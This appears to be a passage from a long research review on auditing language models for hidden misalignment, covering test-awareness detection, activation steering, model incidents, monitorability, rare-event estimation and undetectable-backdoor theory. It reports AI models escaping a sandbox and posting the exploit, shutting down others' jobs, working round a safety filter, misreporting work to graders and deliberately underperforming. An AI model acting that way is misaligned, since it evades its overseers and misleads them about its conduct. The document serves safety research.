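The other tool, an activation verbalizer, describes a single activation in English. It is related to the verbalizers in natural language autoencoders. The researchers applied it to the marker that opens the model's turn, where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. A language model then judged whether each description mentioned a test. The two tools agreed only weakly, and Anthropic took its figures from the verbalizer.

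By this count, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unverbalized, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. If the verbalizer is right about the rest, the true rate could be from about 8 to 17 percent of turns. About 29 percent of conversations contained some unverbalized awareness, a higher figure because a single such turn is enough to count a conversation.

For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic and found test awareness in seven, or 0.3 percent, so the verbalizer evidently does not describe everything as a test. But a coding session is less dramatic than an invented emergency, and Anthropic warns that false alarms might be more common in real high-stakes situations.

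In one scenario, a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium from the model, which was playing a shopping assistant on an illegal online marketplace. The model refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation without suggesting that the request was fake, but the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. In another, a bank customer hinted at suicide and the model gently mentioned crisis lines, while the verbalizer described an assistant being graded against a rubric. Both replies would have been right whether the scenario was real or a test, so suspicion alone doesn't show that good behaviour is an act.

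Where the model suspects a test matters more than how often it does on average. Suspicion was especially common when the model faced being shut down, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or discovered wrongdoing during a routine task. These scenarios are the closest to what pessimists worry about. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 29 percent of conversations, an audit still finds 71 percent of the misbehaviour it would otherwise have found. If the model suspects a test in 99 percent of the scenarios that offer it a chance to seize power, the audit finds only 1 percent of the misbehaviour it would otherwise have found in those scenarios. Anthropic noticed no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on scenarios where it suspected a test and on the others, which is mildly reassuring.

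### Turning the suspicion down

The researchers then tried to make the model less aware of being tested and repeated the audits. Anthropic prepared three directions from paired prompts. One contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the last contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. They subtracted a small multiple of one direction from the activations at every token and in every layer:

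a′ = a − 0.1 · v

Here a is the original activations and v is the direction, scaled so that a strength of 1 would match the average size of the activations in the middle layer. Strengths much above 0.1 began to produce garbled or strange outputs. As a control, the researchers also subtracted directions unrelated to alignment, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

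The model wrote less often about being tested and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but the judge gave no conversation more than 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its suspicion of being tested reduced, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without any intervention. These tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and a slightly different set of scenarios.

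Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos Preview card appeared, despite a finding it called moderately concerning. Suppressing the same kind of representation increased deceptive behaviour more in this model than in any previous generation. Without this white-box experiment, the behavioural scores would have given too favourable a picture of the model.

The experiment is less informative when it finds only a small effect, which may mean that the model behaves well whether or not it suspects a test, or that the researchers removed only part of the suspicion. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the separate report on Mythos Preview, acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests. The researchers also did not apply the method to their most realistic audits, in which the model used real tools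 on isolated computers.

Steering can also have unexpected effects. In one session, the model had been searching a running program's memory for passwords. When researchers turned down a feature for unsafe code, the model no longer thought of the search and tried ordinary methods. When they turned the feature up, it also searched less, but because it refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a large one made it less common. These results complicate the idea of repairing a model by turning down its bad features.

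### What the model represented when it misbehaved

Earlier versions of Mythos Preview caused a few dozen significant incidents inside the company. In one test, a version was asked to escape from an isolated computer and contact a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. When a researcher wanted to end only one evaluation job, another version shut down all of its colleagues' evaluation jobs.

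Some of these versions also hid what they had done. In one case, the instructions forbade the model to read certain database records containing the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. It then submitted the answer with a wider margin of error than it needed, reasoning in writing that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active then, but no worrying feature was active when it wrote the search. The written reasoning already revealed the concealment, so the internals mainly added evidence that the broad search was an honest mistake.

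In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model looked for a way round the filter. Sparse autoencoder features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations were active while it wrote the workaround, but the verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected that the model was getting round a check, but not whether it thought this was wrong. An auditor with only one of the tools could have concluded much more confidently that the model did, or did not, think it was doing something wrong.

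The best evidence that a model's internals can reveal what its written reasoning leaves out comes from an episode during training. The model had to complete a task without macros, a kind of small program, but it used them anyway and added an unused line of code stating that it hadn't. Its activations indicated that it was thinking about how a grader would see its work, though it had written nothing about this. The researchers did not test whether these hidden thoughts affected what it did.

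Anthropic found some such episodes by searching training transcripts for places where features linked to deception, cheating or distress were unusually active. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded those in which the model being trained was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. Anthropic fixed some of the problems it found this way but did not train directly on the feature activity.

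Model internals were less helpful for finding where the bad behaviour came from. Researchers struggled to connect changes during training to particular internal representations, because a feature's effect often changed as training went on. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of the behaviour, much as the winning teams in the hidden-objective audit had relied on training data.

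The audits also failed to foresee the worst incidents. Before employees could use the first version as an agent, Anthropic gave its testers 24 hours to look for serious problems, including through an audit with the model's awareness of testing turned down. The testers found no coherent bad goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. Long sessions on networked computers are hard to simulate, and the worst acts were rare. Many of these acts were not concealed, so awareness of testing can't fully explain why the audits missed them.

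### What the low-risk verdict rests on

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had found no sign of coherent misalignment, its term for a consistent set of bad goals that affects most of what a model does. This could mean that the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies, that it had hidden them, or that the tests had never brought them out. Anthropic had moderate confidence that the first explanation was much more likely.

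Its argument that the model isn't hiding anything is mostly that the model isn't good enough at hiding. In one test, researchers gave models a password and told them never to reveal it, and none could reliably keep it secret through long conversations. In another, they asked models to perform a harmless act 1 percent of the time, since a model that misbehaved that rarely might pass an audit and still do harm across millions of uses. Over 4,000 attempts, Mythos Preview should have done it about 40 times. It never did when it had to find its own source of randomness, and did so only twice when the prompt included a random string.

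These behavioural tests are meant to show that a model lacks an ability, but a model could fail them on purpose. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because the model would have had to plan its failures without leaving any trace in its reasoning. But testers found one transcript in which Mythos Preview, choosing among several suspiciously good answers to a test of AI research ability, deliberately picked a worse one to look less suspicious. The argument that models lack the ability will also weaken as they improve, and Mythos Preview was already somewhat better than its predecessors at carrying out a secret task without being caught.

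Anthropic relies first on monitored use by its own employees to catch problems the tests may have missed. Because this work is real, a model can't do well on it by recognising a test. But real work is less varied than an audit and rarely puts a model in extreme situations. For those situations, Anthropic relies on audits and on the experiments that reduced the model's awareness of being tested.

The verdict would therefore probably be the same without the white-box evidence, but it would have less support for the unusual circumstances where a catastrophic disposition is most likely to show. That evidence also made it more plausible that the incidents were reckless attempts to finish a task, as Anthropic believes, rather than steps towards a hidden goal.

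Anthropic tested its audit four times by planting faults in models. In the most recent test, the model inserted bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but monitoring of the model's work and the tools that screen training data both caught it. Anthropic accepts that an audit may miss behaviour that its scenarios never trigger. It adds that a model with this fault would have done no harm in the company's current use, because nothing there would have set it off. A new tool that kept such a file could trigger the fault.

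### Who checks the auditor

In these audits, the developer examines its own models with tools it built. The verbalizer was an earlier version of Mythos Preview, trained to describe activations, and Claude models also served as graders and monitors. To guard against collusion, researchers spent tens of hours reading samples of transcripts themselves and found no sign that the graders were colluding with the model.

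Outsiders tested some parts of the case. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Claude's work inside Anthropic. The attacks exposed several new weaknesses, though none as serious as those Anthropic already knew about. The monitor caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. Another outside group gave an early version of Mythos Preview the beginning of a transcript in which the model had started to undermine a research project. It was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue undermining the project. Neither test checked what Anthropic's researchers read from the activations.

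Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrusted AI, challenged the claim that the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. But its critique considers current assessments less than critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, a reassuring verdict on Mythos Preview may be correct without being evidence that the audit works.

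*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises similar doubts about a later model. It argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of being tested, and that agreement among evaluators from the same model family may only reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts were more confident than the methods justified, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### Words the model is ready to use

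A verbalizer may invent details, and a dictionary may lack the feature an auditor needs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July, presents a method that depends on neither. It looks for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation in one layer would alter the model's later output. Let h_ℓ,t be the activations passing through layer ℓ at token t, and let h_final,t′ be those in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The researchers average the effect of one on the other over tokens and over 1,000 varied prompts:

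J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

To read a new activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the table that produces the scores, norm rescales the activations, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging shrinks effects peculiar to one prompt. If an activation raises the score of "test" by 3 on every prompt, the average effect is 3. If it raises "Paris" by 5 on one prompt in 1,000 and has no effect on the rest, the average is 0.005.

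When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, it wrote only the numbers. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words about thought and consciousness. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or recognised that a search result contained hidden instructions.

Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of them. They compare it with the global workspace, which, according to a theory in neuroscience, makes a small amount of information available to many brain processes at once. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison in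 *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic invited their commentary and changed its paper partly in response to their questions.

The lens is useful for audits because strategic thoughts seem to pass through this space. Words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in it during tests in which the model wrote nothing so revealing. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared when the model apparently recognised a test, and removing those representations sometimes exposed malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another trained to write malicious code. Both faults were planted, but the lens did not have to be designed to find either.

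If complex reasoning has to pass through the J-space, a long and careful plan should leave words there, which supports the lab leaders who told Yudkowsky and Soares that they would catch a scheming AI's thoughts. The lens also has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, so an auditor doesn't need to worry that a dictionary never learned the word, as happened with the boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary.

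Much of what a model does happens outside the J-space, however. Anthropic lists fluent speech, simple facts and grammar among the things that don't depend on it. The lens is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows little more than the next word. Its basic version also covers only concepts that fit into one token. Taylor and Bloom suspected that sandbagging worked like a habit in their models, and a disposition of that kind might never enter the J-space.

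The paper also describes a training method that bears on the repair claim. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. This is a kind of repair, and the researchers could partly see how it worked, but they had to know in which situations they wanted better behaviour.

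Outsiders can test the lens on models with public weights, but they can't check what it showed in Claude, whose weights are secret. Neuronpedia hosts readings from several open models, and *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on one.

### Later models and real break-ins

Anthropic reached similar conclusions about Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June 2026. Based on tests of behaviour, it judged the model slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview and about as well aligned as Opus 4.8. The white-box work showed that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that it represented them as transgressions while taking them. The model also often suspected it was being tested, or thought about how it would be graded, without writing this down.

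Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models and scored better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. Greater openness about suspected tests helps auditors, but it also makes the good scores harder to interpret. Anthropic reported another improvement in alignment with Claude Opus 5 in July, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Each of these verdicts compares a model's behaviour with that of its predecessors. Evidence from a model's internals can make such a comparison more or less believable, but could not replace it.

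In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and other Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. To find out why, Anthropic studied the transcript and Mythos 5's written reasoning, then ran newer models through a simulation of the same events. Because the investigation relied on logs of what the model did and wrote, it offers evidence about what careful reading of text can establish after the fact, but little about what a scan of the activations would have found beforehand.

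In the simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. Both models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

The usual worry about test awareness, which the suppression experiments examined, is that a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. Here, models behaved badly when they thought nothing was real. Such a model is dangerous if it ever mistakes a real system for a fake one. An auditor who finds a strong reading for "this is a test" would need to know whether that belief makes the model behave better or worse, and how often the belief is wrong.

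### When written reasoning tells monitors less

Most of the monitoring that caught these incidents relies on reading what models write as they reason. In September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra and warned that such monitoring was becoming less reliable. The model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model's written reasoning contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved. OpenAI measured this both in ordinary conditions and when it gave the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

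OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It saw this mostly when it told the model to evade them, and it found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. So the model seems to misbehave less, but to leave monitors less evidence when it does.

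Part of the concern is Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so more of the reasoning can happen before anything appears in writing. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry-wide standard.

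Training can also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy, because a model rewarded or punished for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic tries to avoid grading the reasoning, but a technical error exposed it to grading in 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists further such exposure among the problems in the company's August 2026 report.

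If monitors of written reasoning catch 90 percent of some kind of misconduct, a white-box method catches half, and their misses are independent, the two together miss 5 percent. If the monitors' rate falls to 60 percent, the combined miss rate rises to 20 percent, and the white-box method would have to catch 87.5 percent to bring it back to 5 percent. No published audit of a real model gives reason to expect that. Looped networks may also make white-box methods harder to apply, because the same layer holds different activations on each pass, and a lens or dictionary fitted to one pass may not work on the next.

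## Attempts to prove what a small network will never do

Every method of auditing a model misses some faults, and nobody knows how many of the most serious ones it misses. A proof from a network's weights that no input leads to a certain output would remove that uncertainty for that output, regardless of which inputs testers had tried. A few researchers have attempted such proofs, or estimates that might serve almost as well, on networks far smaller than any commercial model.

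### What a million tests can miss

Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion. The chance that a million random tests include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.1 percent. Testers would need about 3 billion random inputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. After a million tests without a failure, they could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but a service that answers a billion requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

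Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a failure is much rarer than one in the number of tests, the tests will almost always find no failures. Testing then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. For a service handling a billion inputs a day, the first means a failure every ten days and the second a failure about every 270 million years. Random tests also rely on the model receiving the same mixture of inputs in use, but a change of circumstances or a user attempting a jailbreak can make rare inputs common.

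### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved facts about a network trained to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has one layer, with attention but no neurons, and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, which on average were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

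Each theorem has the form

E[f(correct answer, network's answer)] ≥ b,

where E is the average over all inputs and f is a score, in this case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Any score that people can define precisely would fit the same form. To prove such a theorem, the researchers wrote a program that reads the weights and computes b, along with a mathematical argument that b can never exceed the true accuracy of any network with this design. They measured the length of a proof by how much arithmetic the program has to do.

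The longest proof runs the network on every input, which takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the network's exact accuracy. To shorten the proof, the researchers worked out how the network computes its answer. Its attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so a number gets nearly 500 times as much attention as one that is five smaller. The network then copies what it attends to.

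Since attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers does no more harm than the worst of them alone. For example, if the network is right on related inputs that contain only 40, 9 and 5, and on those that contain only 40, 9 and 17, it must also be right on the input 5, 17, 40, 9. A proof that checks only these simpler inputs needs about 34 million operations, some four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent. The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever it can't rule out a mistake.

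The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They treat all numbers below a certain size as a single case and assume the worst about which of them is present. These proofs take about two million operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70 percent. In general, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and gave looser guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that more closely matched the researchers' simplified account.

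Worst-case reasoning loses accuracy because it combines events that can't happen together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the largest number in the input. When that number is 10, the parts are 0 and 8, and when it is 20, they are 8 and 0. The sum is 8 in both cases, but a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the 70 percent guarantee falls to 35 percent.

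Gross and colleagues could not solve a problem they call compounding structureless errors. The network multiplies several tables of weights together, and each table is close to a much simpler one. When they simplified each table separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, 100 errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10 unless somebody can show why they cancel. The researchers suspect that in many networks this cancellation has no short explanation. The problem would get worse with depth, since each layer can magnify the errors of the one before.

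Even the 95.3 percent guarantee is far from showing that a network will never do something. It leaves nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unaccounted for, and a behavior that appears on one input in a billion could easily fall within such a gap.

Compact proofs may be more useful for grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. An explanation that omits something important gives a loose guarantee, but a vague label for a feature can still get a high score from a language model.

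### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project and where Hilton works, had already begun developing such estimates. In the example of 100 random errors, the estimate would be about 1, while the worst-case guarantee is 10. Such an estimate could be wrong, but it would not become useless merely because a network has many parts.

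Wu and Hilton tested several methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose output tokens that the models produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

The best methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for how much more often it samples them. Suppose a search raises the frequency of a one-in-a-billion output to one in ten, and every input that produces it is 100 million times more common in the search than in ordinary use. To correct for this, each success counts as 10⁻⁸, which gives 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹, the correct probability. The method works only if the search finds such an input.

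Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find an input that produces the output in question. It splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Researchers can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,536 samples of each give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. This method did worse than importance sampling but better than random tests. Wu and Hilton still think methods of this kind are worth pursuing. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a particular output would be infeasible, yet anyone can estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random.

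*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and estimates their probability as zero. The decomposition method tends to overestimate, because parts that are uncorrelated on average may still take extreme values together. Underestimates would be worse for an auditor, who couldn't tell from a zero whether the model was safe or the search had failed.

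ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. Without knowing the structure, estimating it would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

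The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the model meets all three whenever it classifies an input as unobserved, and it does so for one input in a million, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore wants the estimator to use the weights to determine whether the conditions are related. One ARC researcher, writing for himself, describes the aim as breaking a network into simple pieces that can't coordinate with one another, and admits that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants.

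In 2026 the approach beat random sampling on one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of networks made only of layers of neurons, without running them on any input. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes that distribution. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The algorithm tracks the averages, the correlations between neurons and, if more accuracy is needed, finer departures from a bell curve.

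On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the computation needed for N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30 percent.

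These networks had random weights and had learned nothing. Training creates particular relationships between neurons that the algorithm doesn't track, and these relationships would include any disposition the network had acquired. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

### Four hundred unexplained weights

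ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC released it as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand large models fully. One family of these networks is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

To explain a 10-weight network that does this for two numbers, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network is a simple linear function and checked each region. This gave a predicted error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC thinks it has a more or less full explanation of a 32-weight network that handles three numbers. The next network it studied in depth has 432 weights, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time.

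ARC worked out what five of the network's 16 neurons do. One stores the largest number before the latest one, another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum, and three compare the latest number with earlier maxima. Most of the remaining 11 have so many strong connections that ARC could not separate their functions. ARC understood the task well enough to build a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, but could not match its neurons to most of those in the trained network.

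ARC considers a network fully understood only if an explanation can predict its accuracy without assuming that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. A lower standard is to predict the accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation, and ARC would call even that a major breakthrough for the 432-weight network. The five neurons would count as a success by the standard of the Qwen audits, which tested whether a neuron has one main function. But they don't explain why the network is right 95 percent of the time instead of 90, which makes Hilton's very low estimate of how much researchers understand about the best models more plausible.

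Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk at the end of August, still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More work might resolve the difficulty with the 432-weight network. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no further work of any practical kind would help. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any loan approved by slightly altering the application, perhaps by changing the last digits of the amount.

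The theorem has a broad version and a strong one. The broad version applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Testers can query the original model and the backdoored one as often as they like and compare the answers, but they can't look inside either model. Without the key, no efficient method will find even one input on which the two models differ. An efficient method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every input.

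In the strong version, no efficient method can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing, even when the testers have all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model that rely on a layer of random features. For a method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as cryptographers generally believe. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of random weights, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a small pattern hidden in random data. In both cases, the malicious trainer follows the training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers.

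The strong version therefore does not cover language models, which have many layers and learn the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors are possible with other common training methods. The broad version does not guarantee that a backdoor is hidden from someone who reads the weights, so it might be obvious to them.

### A malicious trainer and an ordinary one

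Pessimists mostly fear dispositions that nobody planted. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses how far the theorem applies to them. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Such a model resembles a backdoored one because both behave normally on ordinary inputs and differently on a trigger. The analogy treats the training process as the attacker.

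One objection is that ordinary training involves no secret key and no intent to hide anything. ARC concedes that gradient descent is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic construction. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of factoring certain large numbers, but half of all whole numbers are even and so have 2 as a factor. Most trained networks might likewise be easy to check, although some networks exist that nobody can check.

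However, ARC argues that trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, because people can't follow how they work. The 432-weight network shows that this can happen without anyone trying to hide anything. Training also favours models that look good on its tests, and a model that recognises tests would look good. Testers could fail to set off such a model's bad behaviour even if its trigger used no cryptography, because a real chance to defeat the model's makers is hard to fake.

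The theorem is most relevant to an inspector who receives finished weights, such as a government checking a foreign company's model. If the company might be malicious, the inspector can't rely on a clean result, even from every known test. A developer that trained the model itself is better placed, because it chose the random numbers and can record the whole training run. ARC notes that the secret key would make its own theoretical backdoors easy to detect, and hopes that a record of training could play the same role for a deceptive model. It plans to watch training and note each new structure as it forms, but has no worked-out method yet.

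Another way around the theorem is to check each input as it arrives instead of certifying the whole model. ARC's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies this as a game in which an attacker changes a function so that it misbehaves on a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender must recognise the trigger when it appears. If the original and altered functions differ rarely enough, a defender with unlimited computation can win by training several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers and flagging any input where their majority vote disagrees with the suspect model. With limited computation, no defence works for classes of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden. ARC proved this for general logical circuits, which can express roughly what neural networks can.

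ARC doubts that the successful defence would work against deceptive alignment. The defence relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to act by reasoning about its situation. Training new models could also reproduce whatever made the first one deceptive.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest disabling a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input before the model processes it. This works only if the trigger changes the input by a limited amount, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it. When a model's disposition responds to a whole situation, no small change to the input separates safe behaviour from dangerous behaviour, so the method does little to rebut the repair claim.

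### From 8,320 weights to 405 billion

The sizes of the networks give a rough idea of how far these methods are from the models that people use.

| Network | Weights | What researchers have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Second largest of three numbers | 32 | A more or less complete explanation |
| Second largest of ten numbers | 432 | An explanation of some neurons |
| Largest of four numbers | 8,320 | A short proof of at least 95 percent accuracy |
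| Untrained network, four hidden layers | 327,680 | Estimates that beat sampling |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | No comparable proof or estimate |

Llama has nearly 50 million times as many weights as the network that finds the largest of four numbers, and nearly a billion times as many as the smallest network that ARC could not fully explain. Size is not the only obstacle, since researchers proved more about the first network, with 8,320 weights, than they could explain about the second, with 432. The larger network uses a simple mechanism once, while the smaller one reuses its weights for each of ten numbers. Llama has many layers with both attention and neurons, and far too many possible inputs to check each one, as the brute-force proof does.

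Even a method that scaled would need a precise statement of what to prove. "The answer is the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for "this output contributes to a disaster". Wu and Hilton suggest using another model's classification as the definition, for example whether GPT-4 labels some code as buggy. A proof would then be only as reliable as that model, which a more capable one might fool.

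ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanations it hopes to find. They could be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible, and an algorithm would use them to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. If this worked, developers would know that a catastrophe was very unlikely without knowing what the model was thinking, so the absence claim could be false while the descriptive claim remained true.

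In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's returning executive director calls GPT-5.6 "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic" and estimates that ARC has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

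## Training a model on a reading of its own internals

Even if ARC learned to calculate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, doing so would not make one less likely. Developers who found a bad disposition would still have to remove it, and according to the repair claim, finding it doesn't give them the means. The most direct method would be to train the model on the reading itself until the detector stops flagging the disposition. In item 27 of his list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky warned that this would partly hide the bad thoughts instead of removing them: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

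### One concept, two directions

Suppose a layer can represent some concept along two directions, with strengths a₁ and a₂, and the later layers use only the sum. The model predicts text best when the sum is 1. Developers want the model to stop using the concept, but their probe reads only the first direction, so they add a penalty on a₁ to the training loss:

L = (1 − a₁ − a₂)² + λa₁²

The model starts with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent lowers a₁ to 0.8. The sum is now 0.2 too small, which pushes both strengths up, while the penalty pushes only a₁ down. After the second step, a₁ is 0.68 and a₂ is 0.04. Training ends at a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, where the loss is zero. The probe now detects nothing, but the model uses the concept exactly as it did before. Deleting the concept would have left a loss of 1.

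If the concept did not improve the model's predictions, the first term would not depend on a₁ or a₂. The same penalty would then bring a₁ to zero and leave a₂ at zero, which would actually fix the problem. The outcome therefore depends on whether the concept helps the model score well. Pope and Belrose's argument about secret plans depends on the same condition. Exploiting a reward model's mistakes does help the model score well, so the training objective favors preserving that habit in another form.

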